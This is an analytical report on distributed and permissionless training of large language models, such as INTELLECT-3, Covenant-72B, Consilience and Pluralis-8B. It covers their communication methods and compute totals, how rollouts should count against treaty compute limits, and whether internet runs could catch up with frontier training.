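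INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pre-trained model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It first trained the model to imitate good answers, using all 512 chips, then moved to reinforcement learning on 480 chips, with 128 updating the parameters and 352 generating rollouts. INTELLECT-3 scored higher than Z.ai's finished version of the same base model on all six benchmarks the team used, including 88.0 against 82.0 on AIME 2025 and 69.3 against 61.5 on LiveCodeBench. Some of the improvement may come from the imitation stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

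Senghaas and colleagues don't explain why the company gave up the distributed plan, but they say the cluster needed a fast network of 400 gigabits per second because the slowest all-reduce limits the speed of training. This reason applies to the imitation stage and to the 128 chips that updated the parameters, but not to the other 352, which had no gradients to exchange.

Slow connections alone probably would not have stopped the INTELLECT-3 team from generating rollouts elsewhere. At two bytes per parameter, each version of the model was about 212 gigabytes. Sending one over INTELLECT-2's links would take about 48 minutes, or about two of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute steps. The team discarded a rollout only if more than eight versions of the model had contributed to it.

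The tasks may have been a bigger obstacle. INTELLECT-3 learned to search the web and to fix real software projects, with up to 200 rounds of commands and edits per attempt. For its simpler coding exercises alone, the team needed more than 4,000 isolated environments at once to run and test the model's programs. During INTELLECT-2, such programs ran on contributors' own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues warned that more complex tasks would need stronger isolation.

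INTELLECT-3 also used *in-flight updates*. When a new version of the model was ready, the machines paused, loaded it and continued the same answers, so one rollout could contain parts generated by several versions. Without in-flight updates, each step took more than twice as long. With untrusted contributors, validating a rollout would also require knowing which version generated each part.

Prime Intellect has since released INTELLECT-3.1, which FriendliAI's *INTELLECT 3.1* describes as INTELLECT-3 with additional reinforcement learning on math, coding and agent tasks. The company does not appear to have released an INTELLECT-4 by early December 2026. According to *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026), the more than 2,000 AI agents that the company used to rewrite its coding software that fall ran on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

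### Rollouts at larger developers

Other developers use separate chips for rollouts and updates. Jaghouar and colleagues name Meta's Llama 4 and the open model Tülu 3 as earlier examples of asynchronous reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), about a model trained on AMD chips, describes updating the parameters on one group of chips and generating rollouts on another. But separate groups of chips can share a building, as INTELLECT-3's did, so these examples don't show that any frontier developer generates rollouts at several sites or abroad.

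Generating rollouts at a distant site would be easy for a company with a good private network. Microsoft's network could in theory carry a trillion-parameter model between sites in a fraction of a second, and rollouts tolerate delays of many minutes. A developer that trains in one country and serves users from another could use the serving chips for rollouts when demand is low. INTELLECT-2 remains the clearest documented case of rollouts that crossed borders, though its scale is tiny by comparison.

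### Whether rollouts count as training compute

Mechanically, generating a rollout is *inference*, the ordinary use of a finished model. The chip makes only forward passes and computes no gradients, often using the same software that serves customers. The purpose of generating rollouts is training, because the model's parameters would be different without them.

The 6ND formula leaves this work out, since D is the number of tokens the model trains on. If the workers generate G tokens and the cluster trains on T of them, the compute for this stage is approximately

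C = 6NT + 2NG.

If the cluster trained on every token exactly once, rollouts would make up a quarter of the total compute. Jaghouar and colleagues report a much higher share for INTELLECT-2, about 80 percent, because the workers used 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster (rounded to four elsewhere). By the formula, the workers would have to generate more than 13 tokens for each one the cluster trained on. That is possible if the team discarded most groups because all 16 answers had the same score. Otherwise, the ratio may describe the chips' capacity rather than the operations they performed. INTELLECT-3 used 2.75 chips to generate text for each chip used in training, but generating chips perform fewer operations per hour, so the ratio in FLOP was probably lower.

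The label can determine whether a run breaks a limit. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP to update a model in country A and 9 × 10²³ FLOP to generate the rollouts in country B.

| Rollouts count as | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Inference | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 0 | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |

Under the draft treaty that bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, this stage alone would be illegal by the first count and well within the limit by the second. Country B would host 82 percent of the work by the first count and none by the second. A limit on pre-training compute, which Kryś and colleagues find in several regulatory frameworks, would not cover either country's share.

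Counting all rollouts as training would close this gap, but an inspector would need to know what each piece of generated text was for. In INTELLECT-3's cluster, the same chips generated a mix of training rollouts and answers to benchmark tests. Only the rollouts affected the parameters, but the chips' activity would look much the same for both. A rule would also have to cover rollouts that the developer generated and discarded, since these help select what the model learns from.

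Data from earlier projects is even harder to classify. INTELLECT-3's coding exercises drew heavily on SYNTHETIC-2, which contributors around the world had generated months earlier. Its imitation stage used answers that DeepSeek's R1 model had written for datasets published by others. If all of that inference counted as training, even INTELLECT-3 would have gotten part of its training compute from chips far outside its one cluster.

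## Runs open to outside contributors: Covenant-72B, Consilience and Pluralis

Prime Intellect approved the contributors to INTELLECT-1, and it let outsiders join INTELLECT-2 only to generate rollouts. Other projects have opened pre-training to outsiders. The largest produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that the startup Covenant AI released in March 2026. Covenant AI did not select the owners of the machines that trained it. By the 6ND formula, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

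Covenant AI used a method called SparseLoCo to move updates for a much larger model over the internet, and a scoring system called Gauntlet to keep careless or dishonest contributors from ruining the result.

### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo works in rounds, like DiLoCo, but each worker, or *peer*, sends only the largest entries of its pseudo-gradient and saves the rest for later rounds. Let eᵢ be what peer i has saved so far, starting from zero. Lidin and colleagues describe a round that goes as follows:

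1. After 30 steps alone, the peer computes its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ.
2. It adds most of what it saved: sᵢ = 0.95eᵢ + Δᵢ.
3. It cuts sᵢ into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block (ignoring their signs) and rounds those to 2 bits. The result, cᵢ, is what it sends.
4. It saves the difference for the next round: eᵢ ← sᵢ − cᵢ.
5. Every peer downloads the others' contributions and updates the parameters with the average: θ ← θ − α × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K.

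The outer step size α was 1 for most of the run. Step 4 eventually lets small but persistent changes through. If an entry changes by 0.001 in every round but is too small to send, its saved total reaches about 0.008 after ten rounds and would level off at 0.02. By then it may be among the 64 largest in its block. Step 4 also saves the rounding error, so later rounds can correct it.

With 2 bits, a number can take only four values. The peer also sends each number's position in its block, which takes another 12 bits. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction. Positions make up most of the traffic and could in theory take about 7.4 bits each, but Covenant AI found that packing them so tightly added too much work.

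*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo, and its main experiments used models of up to 2 billion parameters. Covenant-72B was 36 times as large, so the run also tested whether the method scales.

### Gauntlet

The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for AI-related work. Bittensor has many subnets with different tasks, and Covenant AI's training project, Templar, operated Subnet 3. The team had first used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) stress in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* that they had "no control over the users that can register or their hardware".

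Anyone who registers can submit a pseudo-gradient. Each round, a program called a *validator* decides which submissions to use:

1. It quickly checks that each peer is online and has an up-to-date copy of the model.
2. For some of the peers, it measures the model's loss on a little text before and after applying the peer's contribution. A larger drop earns a higher score.
3. It repeats the measurement on text that the peer was assigned to train on and text that it wasn't. A contribution that helps more with the unassigned text gets a negative score.
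4. It combines these results with the peer's long-term rating and selects the best contributions, up to 20 in this run.

Suppose a peer's contribution lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.496 on its assigned text and to 2.498 on other text. Honest training should produce this larger drop on the assigned text. A peer that copied someone else's contribution would have no particular advantage on its own assigned text. Scores also determine payment, so copying costs the peer money. Gauntlet scales contributions relative to their median size so that one peer can't dominate the average by sending huge numbers.

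Gauntlet mainly tests whether a peer's update improves the model, regardless of who made the update or where their chips are. TOPLOC, used in INTELLECT-2, instead checks whether a contributor ran the right model.

### The Covenant-72B run

Covenant AI launched the run on September 12, 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*. It had finished pre-training by early February 2026, when the news site TAO Daily reported it in *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B*. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them web text. Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so 20 peers had at least 160.

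On average, 24.4 peers submitted work in each round and Gauntlet selected 16.9 of them. Covenant AI attracted more peers than it could use so that a replacement was ready whenever one left. As a result, almost a third of the submissions never reached the model. If the rejected peers did their full share of training, the chips performed about 44 percent more operations than the 6ND formula gives.

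In each round of Covenant-72B's training, computing took 20 minutes and the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so compute utilization was 94.5 percent. INTELLECT-1's worldwide exchanges took almost eight minutes, even though the model was a seventh of the size.

The reported connection speeds don't fit these times, however. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. One compressed pseudo-gradient for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take 143 seconds, and downloading 19 other peers' pseudo-gradients at 500 would take ten minutes. The speeds nearly fit if they are in mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times faster. In that case, the peers could download at around 4 gigabits per second, which is common in data centers and rare in homes.

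At the reported pace, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days. The run took up to five months, so slow rounds, pauses and restarts may have taken as much time as training did. Fewer peers joined than Covenant AI had expected, and the team had to extend its training schedule by holding the inner step size constant for 13,500 steps. When the loss stopped improving after about 110,000 steps, the team reduced α to 0.65. Contributors could join and leave freely, but Covenant AI chose the model, the data and the settings.

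### How Covenant-72B compares with centrally trained models

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two similarly sized models, each trained on a single cluster: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2. The test prompts for all scores below contained no worked examples. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. The compute figures come from the 6ND formula.

| Model | Tokens | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
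|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| K2 | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 trillion | 8.4 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 65.6 |
| Consilience | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 24.2 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 1 trillion | 0.6 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 32.7 |

On the full set of seven benchmarks, Covenant-72B beats K2 on three and LLaMA-2-70B on two, a good result for a run that used 43 percent less compute than LLaMA-2-70B. But Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", because the models differ in their data, tokenizers and training methods. Covenant-72B's last 14 billion tokens, for instance, included a lot of instructions, code and mathematics, which may have helped it on exam questions. As with INTELLECT-1, nobody trained the same model on the same data in one cluster,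 so the effect of distributed training at this size is unknown.

LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, says Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Covenant AI later trained a chat version on another 14.8 billion tokens, outside the open run. The chat version scored 63.9 on the GSM8K math problems, against 52.2 for LLaMA-2-70B's chat version and 79.0 for K2's.

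### The anonymity of the peers

Bittensor's white paper, quoted in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), states that the network's miners "can exist globally and anonymously". The blockchain records an identifier for each peer. Lidin and colleagues found at least 70 identifiers whose contributions entered the model. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identifier can change owners. But one person could also have registered several identifiers, so the number of people or companies could be higher or lower.

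Neither the technical report nor Covenant AI's announcements name the countries where the chips were. TAO Daily describes a "global network", which may refer only to who was allowed to join. Seventy peers in an international cryptocurrency project were probably in more than one country, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for INTELLECT-1, whose developers reported five countries.

BlockEden.xyz's April 2026 blog post *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* claims that the miners used home internet connections. That is hard to reconcile with machines of eight B200s. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz of the rival project Macrocosmos puts the cost of renting such a machine at about $50 an hour and objects that "almost no one can join". At that price, 80 days of computing would cost about $1.6 million for the selected peers and about $2.4 million for all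 active peers.

Most of these machines were therefore probably in commercial data centers, whose operators would know where the chips were and who was paying for them. Peers exchanged their pseudo-gradients through storage accounts at the American company Cloudflare, which would normally keep account details and see the internet addresses of uploads. The peers were anonymous to the public and perhaps to Covenant AI, but a government that could obtain these companies' records might have been able to identify many of them.

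### Consilience: small exchanges at every step

Nous Research, an American AI startup, handled slow connections differently when training Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. The peers training the model exchanged results at every step, in extremely compressed form. The method comes from DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), which Nous developed into a family of methods called DisTrO. Nous's *Democratizing AI* compares the method to JPEG image compression.

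With DeMo, each worker builds up its own momentum, or running average of past gradients, whereas in ordinary training all workers have the same one. The worker then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of smooth and fast-changing wave patterns. It sends the few strongest patterns and their positions, and the other workers use them to reconstruct an approximate update. Nous found that workers on its training network, Psyche, could send just whether each pattern was positive or negative instead of its strength, which reduced messages to less than a third of their previous size. Workers also started the next step while the previous results were still in transit.

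Psyche uses the Solana blockchain to record who is taking part and to assign data. Nous limited its first network to approved contributors because it had no practical way to check their work. Two machines produce slightly different results from the same data even when both contributors are honest, so a strict check would reject honest work and a loose one would let an attacker gradually steer the model.

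Nous planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of the plan. It had used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven benchmarks, and its 24.2 on MMLU is no better than guessing. Nous used broad web data with no final phase of higher-quality text, and it stopped long before the end of a schedule designed for 20 trillion tokens, so the low scores don't show that DeMo works badly.

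Psyche Foundation, which publishes the models, last updated a Consilience checkpoint in August 2025. Nous then announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would move "from provability to performance", with smaller experiments and further training of existing models. One result was Hermes 4.3, built on a 36-billion-parameter model by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Nous reports in *Introducing Hermes 4.3* that 24 Psyche nodes carried out the model's post-training. Nous describes Psyche's hardware as distributed "worldwide" but doesn't list the countries in its accounts of Consilience.

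### Pluralis: splitting the model itself

Each peer in Covenant-72B and Consilience needed enough memory for the entire model. Pluralis Research instead uses pipeline parallelism over the internet, which splits the model's layers across enough machines that a contributor needs only one graphics card. The heavy traffic between the machines makes this difficult.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis did this for Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model. For one text of 4,096 tokens, the machine with the first layers must send 5,120 numbers per token, a total of 671 megabits at 32-bit precision. That takes more than three seconds over a 200-megabit-per-second connection, and the model has six such handovers in each direction.

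Pluralis makes the handovers smaller by restricting what the layers can produce. The last table of weights in each part of a layer, W, has to take the form

W = Z × Uᵀ,

where U is a table with 5,120 rows and only about 51 columns, shared by all machines. Training adjusts Z. Everything the layers add to the intermediate results is then a combination of the same 51 patterns, so the sender can describe it with 51 numbers per token. The receiver uses U to recover all 5,120 without loss. The handover shrinks a hundredfold, to 6.7 megabits. The cost is a less flexible model, since the same design without this restriction would have about 12 billion parameters. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, had earlier used the idea over connections as slow as 80 megabits per second and found that training progressed as well as in a data center.

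The layers of Pluralis-8B formed seven stages, and several machines held copies of each. Every 20 steps, the copies averaged a random 5 percent of their parameters in the background. If a machine went offline, the software sent its work to another machine holding the same stage.

The run lasted from May 14 to June 23, 2026, and processed 500 billion tokens. Pluralis measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP of compute, about half as much as INTELLECT-1. The step-size schedule was designed for 1.3 trillion tokens, so the run ended well before the schedule did. Training loss ended at 2.41. Pluralis also trained a reference model in a data center for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from compression. Per unit of the chips' peak speed, the distributed run processed tokens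 at 63 percent of the rate of a standard model on H100s.

Contributors supplied 330 nodes over the run, mostly with gaming or workstation cards, but Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time. Its software received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of those addresses at least once. The run was permissionless in that Pluralis didn't select contributors, but their machines had to meet requirements for memory, bandwidth and latency.

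Pluralis provided much of the compute. Its public dashboard showed the company's share at 92 percent on May 19, just before outsiders filled the run. Even after that, only Pluralis machines ran the first and last stages, which held 12 of the model's 32 layers, and four of its machines remained in each of the other five stages. If these machines were as powerful as the ones in the first and last stages, the company supplied about 56 percent of total capacity when the run was most productive. Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of all the stages. Avraham and colleagues' statement that no single party ever has the full model in their system was therefore true of the outside contributors but not of Pluralis.

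Less is public about where the contributors were. The dashboard showed their geographic distribution, but Avraham and colleagues don't name any countries. The admission limit for round-trip signal time was 80 milliseconds, and the median was 28. In 80 milliseconds, light can travel through 8,000 kilometers of fiber and back, so the limit allows transatlantic connections but excludes the longest routes. To join, contributors needed an access token from the model-sharing site Hugging Face but could leave the email field blank, according to Pluralis' *Quick start*. The guide also explains how to use a rented machine, so contributors may not have been in the same place as their chips.

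Erfan Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* documents where the machines were in a smaller Pluralis project. Fourteen Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated rollouts for a single B200 chip across an ocean. Like INTELLECT-2, the project used reinforcement learning rather than pre-training.

### The announced trillion-parameter run

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie", as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports. The company also accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over the network. Steeves, known online as Const, took over Subnet 3 with a new project, Teutonic. He wrote, "We are going to train 1 Trillion", according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. BlockEden.xyz reported that the run would take place within about four weeks.

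Teutonic's known releases up to August 2026 include no trained model of that size. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* documents the main release, a much smaller model that has 8.6 billion parameters despite its name. Teutonic also abandoned the shared training rounds of Covenant-72B for a competition. Miners downloaded the current best model, called the champion, trained it further on their own and submitted the result. A submission replaced the champion if its loss was reliably lower on the same test texts. Between June 2 and August 10, 2026, the project held 2,163 contests, and the challenger won 203. The final release was the 191st champion.

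This method needs hardly any communication during training, because miners exchange a model only after they finish improving it. Each winner could have been in a different country from the last. The total compute is unknown, since miners chose their own hardware and data, and more than 90 percent of the challenges did not change the model. Teutonic-I scored 75.3 on MMLU, above Covenant-72B's 67.1. But its developers haven't documented the training data or whether miners had trained on benchmark questions, so the score may overstate the model's abilities.

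The next model was also far short of a trillion parameters. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the project's description posted by the user greyAll, lists 110 billion parameters, of which about 7.3 billion are active for each token. In August 2026, the parameters were still random, ready for miners to start training. Miners would have to train the model on about 11 trillion tokens to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

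Other projects have tried larger models without using more compute. Cruz's Orion-100B split its 100 billion parameters over 48 A100 chips. It processed only 1.1 billion tokens in about two days before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. The run used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Cruz describes the infrastructure as "globally distributed", although all five data centers were in the United States. The run was not yet open to untrusted contributors. In May 2026, another Bittensor project showed that it could train a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes, as Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week*, but the summary doesn't say how many tokens were used.

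Open Athena's Marin run is larger than Covenant-72B, but it doesn't pool chips from outside contributors. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the compute. The run is open in that the public could follow the training live and inspect the code and records. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. When the run began in September 2026, Open Athena expected pre-training to finish on December 1. Covenant-72B remains the largest documented run that pools chips from outside contributors.

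## How large the runs have been

The table lists the main training runs that spanned long distances or several data centers, from smallest to largest. "Computed" means the total was calculated with the 6ND formula from the developer's parameter and token counts. "Disclosed" means the developer published the total, and "estimated" means outsiders inferred it from indirect evidence.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Basis | Peak chips |
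|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Computed | 48 A100s |
| Google's run across four US regions | 12 billion | Not published | 1.7 × 10²² | Computed, assuming 20 tokens per parameter | Not published |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Disclosed | About 60 outside machines, plus the company's own |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Computed | 112 H100s |
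| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Computed | Not published |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Computed | At least 160 B200s |
| Gemini Ultra | Not published | Not published | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Estimated | Not published |
| GPT-4.5 | Not published | Not published | Roughly 1–5 × 10²⁶ | Estimated | Not published |
| Gemini 2.5 | Not published | Not published | 0.5–5 × 10²⁶ | Estimated | 18,000–180,000 TPUs (estimated) |

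The next-largest run in the table after Covenant-72B is Gemini Ultra, which used about 40 times as much compute. Google and OpenAI used several data centers for each of the last three runs, but neither company has published how far apart the data centers were. Gemini 2.5 used perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, but it may have been trained on a single campus.

The estimates are much less certain than the computed figures. Epoch AI places Gemini Ultra only roughly, in a group of models trained with around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that includes GPT-4 and Llama 3. The main evidence for GPT-4.5 is its likely training cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less.

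INTELLECT-2 is missing because Prime Intellect did only the last stage of its training and didn't publish the number of tokens the workers generated. The budget for that stage, about 50,000 chip-hours on H100s, sets an upper limit of 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at full speed. Chips run far below full speed when generating text, so the true figure is probably a small fraction of that. It also excludes the compute Alibaba used to train the starting model.

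### How far behind the frontier

How far these runs are from the frontier depends on the model chosen for comparison. Here are four possibilities:

| Yardstick | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of INTELLECT-1 | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, 2025) | At least 5 × 10²⁵ | At least 860 | At least 110 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 1,700 | Under 210 |
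| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 8,000 | About 1,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Nearly 10²⁷ | Nearly 17,000 | Nearly 2,100 |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and the common claim that internet runs are a thousand times smaller than the frontier compares them with Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra may have overtaken it. In *AI*, an issue of his newsletter, Parekh (2026) cites a New York Times calculation that training GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10²⁷) operations. The Behemoth figure comes from applying the 6ND formula to Epoch AI's counts of 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion training tokens.

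The Claude figure comes from Anthropic itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer, charts how well Anthropic's models predict text after pre-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also discloses that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less" and notes a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning.

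Since 10²⁶ FLOP is a ceiling, those models used at most about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have used only about 60 times as much. The ceiling applies only to "most" models, though. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and speculates that the first version of Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or around 630 times as much as Covenant-72B.

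Comparing a run with Grok 4 mainly shows how much compute a rich company can gather. For an agreement meant to prevent dangerous models, the amount of compute a highly capable model needs matters more, and the largest runs are a poor guide to that. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on many useful tasks. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year.

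Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosure. Epoch AI had estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, within a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which it marked as speculative. The ninefold range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly as wide as the difference between Grok 4 and a typical Claude. Both estimates are for 2025 models, so Kaplan's statement about 2026 doesn't directly contradict either one.

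The accounting also differs between developers. The estimate for Covenant-72B leaves out peers' work that never reached the model, which may have added 44 percent to the operations performed. Epoch AI's estimates cover the final training run and exclude experiments. Epoch AI also raises the unsettled question of whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated some of its data. Including it could change some totals a great deal.

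凤凰网 reports that McCandlish said publicly that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could by itself miss quite capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about half of the 10²⁴ that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

### Would internet runs catch up?

Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the compute of decentralized training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The frontier was growing about fivefold. If both continued, internet runs would gain on the frontier by a factor of four each year, and the time to parity would be

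t = log(gap) / log(20/5).

By this calculation, a gap of 1,000 would take 5.0 years to close, slightly less than the five and a half years that Epoch AI states, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. The difference probably comes from rounding, since Consilience, the largest run on Epoch AI's list at the time, was about 1,700 times smaller than Grok 4. If the gap is measured from the ceiling for most Claude models, it is 210 and would take 3.9 years to close.

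Uncertainty about the frontier's growth has a similar effect. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for that growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, which puts parity 4.3 to 5.7 years away if the gap is 1,000-fold.

But neither trend seems likely to last until parity, because the run required would be so large. If the frontier grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP after five and a half years. That is 70 times the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of the hypothetical 10-gigawatt run over 23 power plants, which Epoch AI expected to need about as much computing power as all the AI chips in operation in 2025. At parity, volunteers and small companies would be carrying out a run of 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, though better chips would reduce the electricity it needed.

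The 20-fold rate also started from a very small base. Covenant-72B's compute divided by 600,000 is 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 at half its peak speed could perform in less than half an hour. Early projects could grow enormously by adding a few dozen chips, but later ones need much more money. Renting the machines for Covenant-72B would have cost roughly $2.4 million, including those of peers whose work the validator rejected. At the same price per operation, a run 20 times larger would cost about $48 million, and another 20-fold increase would raise that to nearly $1 billion.

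### What happened in 2026

Runs since INTELLECT-1 have not kept up with the trend of 20-fold growth a year. That rate would have taken them from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP in November 2024 to 1.2 × 10²⁴ a year later and 2.4 × 10²⁵ by November 2026. Covenant AI's run, which finished pre-training by early February 2026, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times INTELLECT-1's total in a little over 14 months, or between five- and sixfold growth a year.

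Later 2026 runs with known compute were smaller. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, used a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's compute. The total for Teutonic's contests is unknown. Based on the known figures, the largest internet run in late 2026 used about a fiftieth of the compute implied by the trend line drawn from INTELLECT-1.

Two runs are too few to establish a new growth rate, and a single well-funded project could change the trend. They do show how much the date when internet runs would catch up with the frontier depends on the growth rate. If internet runs grow 5.5-fold a year and frontier runs grow fivefold, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take more than 70 years.

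Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may also have slowed. If GPT-6 Astra took 10²⁷ FLOP, it used only twice as much compute as Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, about 15 months before the New York Times published its figure. Epoch AI had projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, after estimating that Grok 3 was the first in February 2025. Kaplan's statement suggests that projection was too high, since most of one leading developer's releases stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Slower growth would make the largest runs easier to catch up with, though companies are still building larger data centers and could use them for much bigger runs.

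### Folding@home and Bitcoin as ceilings

Whether internet runs can grow much larger depends more on how many chips their organizers can attract than on bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's developers could have trained a model eight times larger over the same links by sending only a quarter of the entries, as 4-bit numbers. Keeping the training data in proportion to the model would also take about eight times as many tokens, so the compute would rise 64-fold. Exchanging data while the chips compute could allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute. With both changes, a run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 30 times more than Covenant-72B used.

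Covenant-72B supports this view, since its developers ran short of contributors rather than bandwidth.

Epoch AI looked for precedents. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates how proteins move, for use in drug research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days,

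2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about 44 times the compute of Covenant-72B and similar to that of GPT-4, but only a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's. The estimate is generous because it assumes that every machine stays at the peak for all 100 days and that communication takes no time. Splitting a run among thousands of workers also makes training less efficient. If 10,000 workers need six times as much compute for the same quality, as Epoch AI calculated from the DiLoCo scaling study, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be equivalent to one of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single data center.

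The Bitcoin network suggests that runs could be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that its operators have built about $30 billion worth of machines and facilities. The machines do little except compute Bitcoin's hashes and couldn't train a language model, so the comparison is only about money. The same sum spent on AI would buy a site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or six times the training compute of Grok 4. Bitcoin shows that a cryptocurrency can attract investment on that scale, but it first had to become one of the world's most valuable assets.

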